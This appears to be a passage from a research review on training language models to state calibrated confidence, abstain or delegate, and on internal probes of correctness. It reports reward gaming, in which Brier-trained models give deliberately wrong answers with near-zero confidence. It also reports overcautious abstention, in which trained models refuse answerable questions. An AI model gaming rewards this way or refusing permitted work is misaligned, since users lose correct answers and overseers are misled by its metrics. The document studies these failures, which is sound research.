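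Tan and colleagues tested other rewards. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct for 500 steps on each of several datasets, including the mathematics datasets BigMath and DeepMath. They then sampled 16 responses to each test question from the same dataset. The table shows some of their results, along with the expected reward for honestly attempting a question with a 60% or 30% chance of success. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under all five rewards.

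| Reward | Honest attempt, 60% chance | Honest attempt, 30% chance | BigMath accuracy | BigMath ECE | DeepMath accuracy | DeepMath ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67.4% | 0.317 | 42.4% | 0.569 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 66.8% | 0.024 | 40.6% | 0.047 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 0.12 | −0.12 | 67.1% | 0.039 | 0.02% | 0.005 |
| Correctness and log score | −0.07 | −0.31 | 63.4% | 0.083 | 0.00% | 0.005 |
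| Brier only | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.01% | 0.005 |

The model trained only on the Brier score got about one answer in ten thousand right, but its ECE was almost perfect, at 0.005, because it had learned to give wrong answers and state almost no confidence in them.

The *log score* in the table, another standard measure of probability forecasts, adds ln *q* to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Like the Brier score, its expected value is best when a forecaster states the true probability, but its penalties have no limit. With a correctness bonus of 1, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. A larger bonus lowers this cutoff but never to zero. Damani and colleagues therefore recommend a *bounded* scoring rule, whose largest penalty is finite. Under such a rule,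 a large enough bonus can always make honest attempts worthwhile.

A bounded rule isn't sufficient by itself. The doubled Brier score is bounded, but with a bonus of 1, giving up scores better than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50%. An unbounded rule can also work with some care. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of the log score to about a fifth, accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only for correctness. They also suggest keeping stated confidence slightly away from 0 and 1.

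A reward that can be gamed doesn't always lead to gaming. Doubling the Brier term did no harm on BigMath but destroyed accuracy on DeepMath, and Tan and colleagues leave the reason for the difference to future work. Gaming can also be partial, which makes it harder to notice. On their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the doubled term reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. Models that gamed the reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is more honest than a confident guess, but they could often have answered those questions.

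Even with RLCR's reward, a model can look well calibrated on average because its errors cancel out. The model trained with this reward was overconfident by only 2 points on BigMath as a whole, but it was overconfident by 19 points on the hardest third of the problems and underconfident by 9 on the easiest third. Its confidence changed too little with difficulty, so it would be badly overconfident if used only on hard problems.

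### Confidence that varies too little

This may be partly because models rarely state low confidence during training. Wang and colleagues found that three open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses only the model's own responses, so a model that almost never states 30% is almost never rewarded for it, even when 30% would have scored higher. Wang and colleagues also prove that training adjusts each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already uses it. After they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

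To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence values. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 80% for each right response and 30% for each wrong one. Across all 50, the targets average 60%, which matches the success rate. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate mistakes. With this step added before RLCR, ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

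The lack of variety matters most when users can tolerate few errors. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the largest share of questions a model can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, while keeping errors to 5% of its answers. An RLCR model got 73% of mathematics questions right but could answer only 0.8% of them under this limit. If a model gives hundreds of answers the same top confidence and 10% of them are wrong, no confidence threshold can separate the correct answers from the wrong ones.

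Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute this to scoring each answer separately, which in practice pushes confidence toward 0 or 1. Their method, CARE, compares answers across many questions. For each of several error limits, it finds the confidence threshold that would let the model answer the most questions within that limit. It then rewards right answers for being above the threshold and wrong answers for being below it. It also rewards the model for using varied confidence values. The share of mathematics questions the model could answer within the 5% error limit rose from 0.8% to 42.4%, while accuracy stayed the same. This is a much larger improvement in deciding when to abstain than one would guess from calibration scores alone.

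### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train abstention directly, without asking for a probability. The simplest way is to collect questions the model can't answer, write "I don't know" as the correct response and fine-tune the model to imitate it. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models trained to abstain when they don't know the answer become more accurate on the questions they still answer, but get fewer questions right in total. Rewording a question can also change whether the model abstains.

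Liang and colleagues combined fine-tuning with a reward for correct refusals. They used questions that are clear but have no answer, such as a mathematics problem that asks for *x*² + *y* without saying anything about *y*. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 worked examples. In the reinforcement learning that followed, about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. On those, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, it earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". They tested several versions on about 2,900 questions:

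| Version | Refused when unanswerable | Refused when answerable | Correct when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuning only, more examples | 78.4% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| Abstain-R1 (full method) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Full method, no penalty for wrong refusals | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Full method, no unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

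Abstain-R1 refused far more unanswerable questions than the original model, with only a small rise in wrong refusals. Without the penalty for wrong refusals, the model refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered. But a version that never saw unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning answered 10 percentage points more of the answerable questions correctly. Learning to abstain therefore lowered accuracy on answerable questions, which a comparison with the original model does not show.

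The reward also teaches the model to detect defective questions, which is a narrower skill than recognizing when its answer is likely to be wrong. If a question clearly has an answer, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point, so guessing is better even with a 1% chance of success. Abstaining is better only if the question is probably defective. This is useful when a user leaves out a necessary detail, but it doesn't encourage the model to abstain when asked for an obscure fact it is likely to get wrong.

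### More refusals without better judgment

Training a model to refuse more often is easier than training it to refuse the right questions. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested how well models choose which questions to refuse, using the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding new items. They gave models access to the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, then asked 700 questions that could be answered from the wiki and 300 about later additions. Models could use both the wiki and their own knowledge, but should have said they didn't know the answers to the 300.

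Three of the models, including Abstain-R1, had been fine-tuned to abstain. All three acknowledged missing knowledge more often than their base models, but attempted fewer answerable questions. The clearest case was Trust-Align 3B, which correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and refused some that other models answered correctly.

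When Thakur and colleagues compared this trade-off across the models they tested, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the best ordinary models that were similarly cautious. Fine-tuning had mostly moved them to a more cautious point on the same trade-off, as one would expect if it changed their decision rule without improving the signal that rule relies on. This evidence comes from three small models and one game, and the test of Abstain-R1 also changed the wording of the prompt, so fine-tuning may work better elsewhere.

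Across 27 models, larger ones answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to correct abstention. Giving models five passages from the wiki raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. When models could request more passages, the rate fell to 46.4%, while answer accuracy rose by less than one point. Extra material on a similar topic can apparently make an unsupported answer look justified.

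When models had no access to the wiki, reasoning before answering significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models where it could be turned on or off, and raised it in none. With reasoning on, models often claimed that an item didn't exist instead of abstaining. Asked about copper horse armor, a later addition to the game, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognized item and would give 0 armor points.

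### How leading models score

Leading models also differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, allows models to abstain. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. The website Live in the Future reports rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and all three companies have since released newer models.

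A hallucination rate of 86% means that, of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, it answered 86% wrongly and abstained on the rest. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 34 wrongly and abstains on 6 has a rate of 34 out of 40, or 85%, although only about 36% of its answers are wrong. A model that refuses every question has a rate of 0%. The rate is therefore a poor measure of a model's judgment unless it is reported with the share of questions the model answers correctly.

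## Transfer from one kind of short question to another

RLCR made a small model almost perfectly calibrated on the kind of question it was trained on. The mildest test of transfer is to ask questions on a different subject while keeping the answers short and easy to mark.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a question alone, whether it would know the answer. After training on trivia, its predictions were somewhat informative about its success on other tasks, but poorly calibrated. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions, using its success rate on similar questions as the target. The model remained moderately calibrated on types of arithmetic question it had not been trained on. Later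 experiments show more clearly which part of the skill transfers.

### From HotpotQA to six other datasets

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models on six other datasets without further training. SimpleQA and TriviaQA ask for facts, MATH-500 and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, GPQA has multiple-choice science questions written by experts, and CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The model trained with RLCR, which rewards calibrated confidence as well as correct answers, had an average ECE of 0.21 on these datasets, much worse than its 0.03 on HotpotQA. That was still roughly half the 0.40 the same model had before any training. Ordinary RLVR, which rewards only correctness, raised the ECE slightly, to 0.46.

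Average AUROC also rose, from 0.54 to 0.68. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two other models, ECE on the six datasets fell from 0.48 to 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.28 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B.

All six datasets have short answers that a program or another model can check against a key. The experiment therefore shows transfer across subjects, but does not test transfer to essays, advice or long tasks.

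Other sources of confidence transferred less well. A separate classifier trained to predict the RLVR model's errors had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA but 0.24 on the other six datasets, where its AUROC was only 0.58. The RLVR model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence on HotpotQA, but on the other six their AUROC fell to 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. RLCR's advantage came from the non-mathematical datasets, while token probabilities ranked answers better on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

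Training the model to abstain was a poor substitute for training it to state confidence. Damani and colleagues gave another copy of the model half a point for saying "I don't know", then told it to answer every test question and state its confidence. Its ECE on the six datasets was 0.35 and its AUROC was 0.59. With a fixed reward for abstaining, a model learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold, here 50%, so it doesn't learn to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance.

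The averages also hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after RLCR | AUROC before training | AUROC after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
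| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Discrimination improved on every dataset, though only slightly on GPQA. Calibration improved greatly on four datasets, barely changed on GSM8K and became much worse on CommonsenseQA. The model had learned something about which of its answers were more likely to be correct, but its confidence often did not match its accuracy.

The model's inaccurate confidence estimates worsened its Brier scores. On every dataset except TriviaQA, its score was no better than if it had ignored the individual questions and always stated its accuracy on that dataset. On SimpleQA, for example, it scored 0.24, while always stating 12% would have scored 0.11. This is not a practical alternative, because nobody knows a model's accuracy on new questions in advance.

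The model's confidence was also less consistent on unfamiliar questions. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same HotpotQA question, the model's confidence in the different answers added up to about 100%, as it should when only one can be right. On other datasets, the total was often above 100%.

### A conflicting result for the Brier score

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, found that a reward based on the Brier score did not improve calibration on new questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (factual questions that people had typed into Google), then tested it on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The model's answers were fixed in advance, and training changed only the uncertainty it stated about them.

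Their own method replaces the right-or-wrong mark with a smoother target. The model answers each question several times. A program converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how widely they are spread using von Neumann entropy. A wide spread suggests that the model is guessing. A formula fitted to marked answers converts the spread into a probability of error. The closer the model's stated uncertainty is to that probability, the higher the reward.

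| Model | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states only a number | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Untrained, reflects first | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based reward | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Both trained models wrote a short reflection before giving a number, so it is fairer to compare them with the untrained model that did the same. In that comparison, the Brier reward worsened calibration on GSM8K by 11 points, although it improved the ranking.

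The disagreement with Damani and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because RLCR also left ECE almost unchanged on GSM8K (0.22 before, 0.20 after) while AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.74. On these problems, both Brier-based methods made the model's confidence better at ranking its answers but barely changed its calibration. RLCR's average is better largely because the model was very overconfident on some of the other test sets before training. On SimpleQA, where it had got about 13% of questions right with an ECE of 0.81, almost any drop in confidence would have lowered ECE.

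Some differences between the experiments may still matter. RLCR trains answers and confidence together, whereas Jenane and colleagues trained only the confidence. Damani and colleagues also trained a model by applying the Brier score only to the parts of the response that discuss and state confidence. That model had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.57 on the six datasets, both worse than RLCR's. Training confidence separately therefore seems to weaken transfer without eliminating it, though this model also started from one already trained for correctness. The practice questions also differed, since HotpotQA supplies paragraphs to read, some of them missing the necessary evidence, while the trivia questions test memory. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

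The entropy-based reward's ECE of 0.03 on GSM8K is impressive, but it comes from one model and one outside dataset. Its AUROC was the same as the Brier reward's, so its advantage was in the confidence levels, not in how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones. The model may have learned how confident to be in general, or its usual confidence may have happened to match its accuracy on GSM8K. Such a match occurred with the RLVR model of Damani and colleagues, which stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything. Its ECE was only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right, but 0.88 on SimpleQA.

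### From mathematics to facts

Transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to other kinds of question, produces similar results. Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLCR on mathematics problems and tested it on five datasets of other kinds. Its average ECE fell from 0.45 before training to 0.25, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.60.

Outside mathematics, the mathematics-trained Qwen3-8B of Wang and colleagues ended with nearly the same AUROC as the model in the other study, but its AUROC had started higher and fallen with training. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test sets, but it suggests that a gain in AUROC can depend as much on how low the model's AUROC was before training as on what the training taught.

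Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR. This made the model's confidence more accurate on the five other datasets (ECE 0.18, AUROC 0.66), but its answer accuracy fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space, apparently a habit from mathematics. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Its confidence then became slightly less accurate (ECE 0.21, AUROC 0.62), so part of the apparent improvement in self-knowledge had come from the formatting habit.

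The mathematics-trained models did worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the plain RLCR version had an ECE of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.52, so its confidence scores barely separated its few correct answers from its wrong ones.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic about the same kind of transfer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with several rewards, including the one used in RLCR. On SimpleQA, the trained model's calibration error was similar to that of much larger models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer questions correctly. They conclude that calibration is a transferable skill separate from accuracy.

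But matching those models is a weak test. Kalai and colleagues found that four models, including Grok 4, would have scored higher on SimpleQA by declining every question when mistakes were heavily penalized. A small model that knows few of the answers can also achieve a low calibration error by always stating low confidence.

Wu and colleagues had less success teaching the decision rule directly. They first put a confidence threshold in each mathematics question and set the penalty for mistakes to match it. The model became more likely to refuse, but the threshold had little effect on how often it did. It refused too often even when mistakes carried no penalty. They got better results by having the model state a probability and applying the threshold afterwards.

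### Deciding before answering

A model can also judge whether it can answer a question before attempting it, as in the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. This takes less computation than writing a full answer and discarding it, but the model can't use its own attempt as evidence. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a question and choose between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system.

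The researchers first had the original model answer each question five times. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were, because guesses are more likely to be right on multiple choice. In reinforcement learning, the model earned 1 point when its decision matched this label and lost 1 point when it didn't. Because training can change which questions a model can solve, the researchers sampled new answers from the trained model before grading its decisions.

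This precaution mattered because fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the labels reduced its mathematics performance to 13% of the original level, which made many of the labels wrong. Reinforcement learning left performance essentially unchanged.

Yang and colleagues scored decisions with *macro F1*. The F1 score for "solve" combines the share of the model's "solve" decisions that are correct with the share of solvable questions it chooses to solve. Macro F1 averages this with the same score for "delegate", so a model can't do well by attempting everything. The table gives their results for reinforcement learning:

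| Model | Tested on | Untrained | Trained on the same subject | Trained on the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Training on science prepared the models for mathematics almost as well as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics prepared them less reliably for science, where Qwen3-4B got less than half of the possible benefit. One possible reason is that the science questions, which cover biology, chemistry, health and physics, require both calculation and remembered facts, so they give practice in judging both.

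The decisions also transferred to 722 Python programming problems, which require a working program instead of a short answer. Before training, both models attempted every problem. Training raised macro F1 from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for the smaller model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the larger one. However, both still attempted too many problems. The smaller model attempted at least 83% of them, although a single attempt solved only about 57%.

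A model could get such results by learning which problems are hard for language models in general. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared each model's decisions with its own success rate over 32 attempts per problem and with the success rate of an unrelated model, OLMoE. When they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, a model's decisions correlated with its own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. When they controlled for the model's own rate instead, the correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09. The models had therefore learned something about their own abilities, though the correlations are modest.

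Another check shows how much a model can gain by recognizing the type of question. The mathematics test combined school problems from GSM8K, harder competition problems and very hard problems from the AIME, an invitational contest. Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among the questions within each source, which preserved only how often the model chose to solve questions from that source. This lowered macro F1 by only 3 to 10 points across six models. Much of the improvement from training therefore came from distinguishing easy sources from hard ones, and a smaller part came from judging individual problems.

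### Reasoning and retrieval

Confidence may also mean different things on different tasks. A model can be uncertain whether it made a mistake in solving an equation, or whether it found the right sentence when looking for a date in a document. *Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that training a model on one kind of uncertainty can make it worse at the other.

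The paper's experiments divide tasks into two families, one centred on reasoning and the other on retrieving or copying information. The benefits of training a model to state its confidence transferred between tasks within each family. In the reasoning family, this training often improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and models began to check their own work and adjust the length of their reasoning to their confidence. But training on one family and testing on the other made both calibration and accuracy worse.

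The proposed remedy is to have the model express its uncertainty about its reasoning separately from its uncertainty about where the evidence is. With this change, supervised fine-tuning was enough to restore transfer between the families. This suggests that the models had useful information about both kinds of error but had to combine it when they could give only a single number.

The finding seems to conflict with RLCR's, where training on HotpotQA improved AUROC on both mathematics datasets even though HotpotQA requires a model to find information in paragraphs. But HotpotQA questions also require combining two facts, so they may train both kinds of doubt. The training method may also matter. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models that imitated bare labels for mathematics became worse than untrained models at judging science questions, while those trained with reinforcement learning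 improved. These explanations are compatible, and either would be a reason to train on a mixture of tasks, as the early experiments on people did.

### A better ranking but a worse-than-zero score

Even among factual questions, a better ranking does not guarantee better decisions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested this with a *selector*, a second copy of Qwen3-14B trained on 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions to predict whether the original model's answers are correct. The researchers then used 500 more TriviaQA questions to convert the selector's scores into probabilities, and showed the user only answers whose probability of being correct was above a chosen threshold.

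On Natural Questions, the selector ranked answers much better than the original model's own judgment did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. The Brier score also improved, from 0.24 to 0.17. But the selector's decisions still averaged −0.012 per question, which is worse than the zero a system would score by refusing every question.

The reason is that the same probability meant different things on the two datasets:

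| Threshold for showing an answer | Shown answers that were right, TriviaQA | Shown answers that were right, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 84% | 54% |
| 85% | 89% | 66% |

The answers exceeded the requested standard on TriviaQA but fell well short of it on Natural Questions. The signal had transferred, but the conversion from signal to probability had not, so the decision rule relied on inaccurate probabilities.

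Strict marking explains part of the shortfall. The program accepted only answers that matched the key exactly. A human annotator, with help from ChatGPT, reviewed some of its marks and found that it had rejected some correct answers. After the corrections, the selector's average score on Natural Questions rose to −0.004, with a margin of error that included zero, the score for always abstaining. The selector might therefore be about as good as always abstaining, but the study doesn't show that it is better.

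Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, examined the conversion step on its own. They took ten confidence measures from the open model Ministral-3-8B, including token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among answers. For each measure, they fitted a correction on one dataset and applied it to another. The table shows the average ECE over the ten measures:

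| Correction fitted on | TriviaQA | SciQ (science) | PopQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

On average, a correction fitted on another dataset was always better than none, but worse than one fitted on the dataset itself. Corrections transferred well between TriviaQA and SciQ, and less well to and from PopQA, whose questions are about little-known people and things. Average AUROC hardly changed when a correction came from another dataset, so nearly all of the benefit came from adjusting the level of confidence.

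A correction fitted on one set of questions can also worsen calibration on another, even when the questions look almost identical. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared GSM8K with GSMHard, which contains the same kind of word problem with larger numbers. Llama-3.1-8B solved 82% of GSM8K and 35% of GSMHard. A correction to its token probabilities fitted on GSM8K lowered ECE on GSMHard by 0.21, but one fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.19.

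The difference in difficulty explains this asymmetry. The model is somewhat overconfident on easy problems, so a correction learned on them lowers its confidence a little, which also helps on hard problems. It is extremely overconfident on hard problems, so a correction learned on those lowers its confidence a lot and makes it badly underconfident on easy ones.

### Confidence that follows difficulty too weakly

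These failures would not occur if a model's confidence fell as fast as its accuracy when questions became harder. Usually it falls more slowly. Suppose a model is calibrated on its practice questions, of which it gets a share *p*₀ right. On new questions it gets a share *p* right, but its average confidence moves only a fraction *b* of the distance from *p*₀ to *p*. Its overconfidence on the new questions is then

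(1 − *b*)(*p*₀ − *p*).

If *b* is 1, confidence follows difficulty fully and there is no error. If *b* is one half and the model gets 60% of its practice questions right, it will state an average confidence of 40% on a set where it gets 20% right, which is 20 points too high, and 75% on a set where it gets 90% right, which is 15 points too low. Shifting all its confidences by the same amount cannot correct both errors. The model may still rank the answers within each set well.

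RLCR's results fit this pattern. On CommonsenseQA, the model got 91% of questions right, so overconfidence can account for at most 9 points of its 30-point calibration error. The rest must be underconfidence, so the model's average confidence was between 61% and 79%. On SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, the same reasoning gives an average confidence between 22% and 46%. Accuracy therefore differed by 79 points between the two datasets, while average confidence differed by between 15 and 57 points.

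Psychologists have long observed this in people and call it the *hard–easy effect*. A common explanation is noise in judging how hard a question is. Difficulty affects accuracy directly but affects confidence only through this imperfect judgment, so confidence changes less than accuracy.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a test that varies only difficulty. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the person's age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, 11 models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. When the task was easier, they tended to be underconfident.

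The researchers also calculated how much each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale from 0 (confidence follows difficulty fully) to 1 (confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all). The six models that answered without extended reasoning averaged 0.73, and one of them, Claude Haiku 3, scored 0.996. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the difference between the groups suggests that more capable models may have less of this problem. The test also makes difficulty unusually easy to see, because a one-year range is obviously harder to hit than a twenty-year range. A trivia question about an obscure scientist may look no harder than one about a famous scientist.

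Training can make a model's decisions about whether to solve a problem respond strongly to difficulty within one subject. Yang and colleagues gave their mathematics-trained Qwen3-4B a new set of problems with difficulty ratings, Omni-MATH, and it chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest group and 5.8% of the hardest. The cues that make a mathematics problem look hard are probably similar across collections, but in a new subject the model has to recognize difficulty from cues it may never have practised using.

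Marked examples from the new subject can supply the missing base rate. Ma and colleagues found that 50 were enough to improve calibration substantially. Srey and colleagues got most of the available reduction in ECE on TriviaQA with eight, but using so few also lowered AUROC by 7 points. This approach requires someone to know in advance what kind of question the model will face and to have marked answers to questions of that kind.

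## Whether one internal signal of correctness serves every task

Recalibration can correct the level of a model's confidence on a new task, but only if something inside the model still separates right answers from wrong ones there. Researchers look for this information with *probes*. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every *token* (a word or word fragment) as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is right. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and answers whose activations lie further along it are more likely to be right.

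If the same internal direction marked correctness on every task, a model that learned to report it on trivia could also report it when judging a proof or a business plan. But if each kind of task has its own direction, trivia training might teach the model to report only the trivia signal, and its confidence on other tasks would improve little.

### From trivia to word problems

In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested probes that use a model's activations before it starts to answer. They recorded the activations at the last token of each TriviaQA question. To get the probe's direction, they took the average activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the question's text.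 Both the probe and the text classifier were trained only on TriviaQA. The table averages the AUROC results over six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
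| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier did slightly better on TriviaQA, but the probe did better on the other factual questions, so the activations contained something more general than clues in the wording. The probe also worked on sums such as 5 plus 2, which a model may have memorized. On GSM8K's word problems it was barely better than guessing. Training it on more questions didn't help, although probes trained on GSM8K itself could predict success there.

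This failure may arise partly because the probe reads the model before the model has done the calculations needed to solve a word problem. The models also seem to have written out little of their working, since they solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, while Llama-3.1-8B solved 82% in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

### Different signals for different skills

Probes that read the finished answer have more information to use. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes two internal sources of information about whether an answer is true, one that depends on the flow of information from question to answer and one contained in the answer itself.

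Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a probe best predicts whether an answer is correct when it reads the model's internal state at the exact answer, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. For one model's TriviaQA answers, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

They then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a measure based on the model's token probabilities, which needs no access to activations. This held even though the scoring counted a consistently reversed ranking as a success. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models represent truthfulness in several skill-specific ways.

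In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on seven datasets. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but not to or from biology or mathematics. Training on six datasets didn't produce a good probe for the seventh, and neither did any weighted combination of the six separate probes. However, a probe trained on all seven was nearly as good on each dataset as a probe trained on that dataset alone.

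Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a shared direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer, because training on one task may not find it. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of true and false statement, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. But they were barely better than chance at detecting when the model changed its answer to please a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all these kinds of material together worked well on each of them. General and task-specific directions can therefore exist in the same model.

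Their results also weaken a common kind of evidence for separate signals, low *cosine similarity* between probes' directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for perpendicular ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for science questions, high-school biology and common misconceptions in five models, and no pair had a similarity above 0.31. But activations hardly vary along most of their thousands of dimensions, and differences there have little effect on a probe's predictions, so two probes with low similarity can still rank answers alike. When Ying and colleagues gave those dimensions less weight, similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

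Azizian and colleagues and Ying and colleagues disagree little in practice. Both found that one probe can serve several tasks if it is trained on examples of each, and that a probe trained elsewhere did not transfer to some kinds of material. The more optimistic results come mainly from ready-made statements. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more realistic tests in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and found that transfer to text written by models remains difficult.

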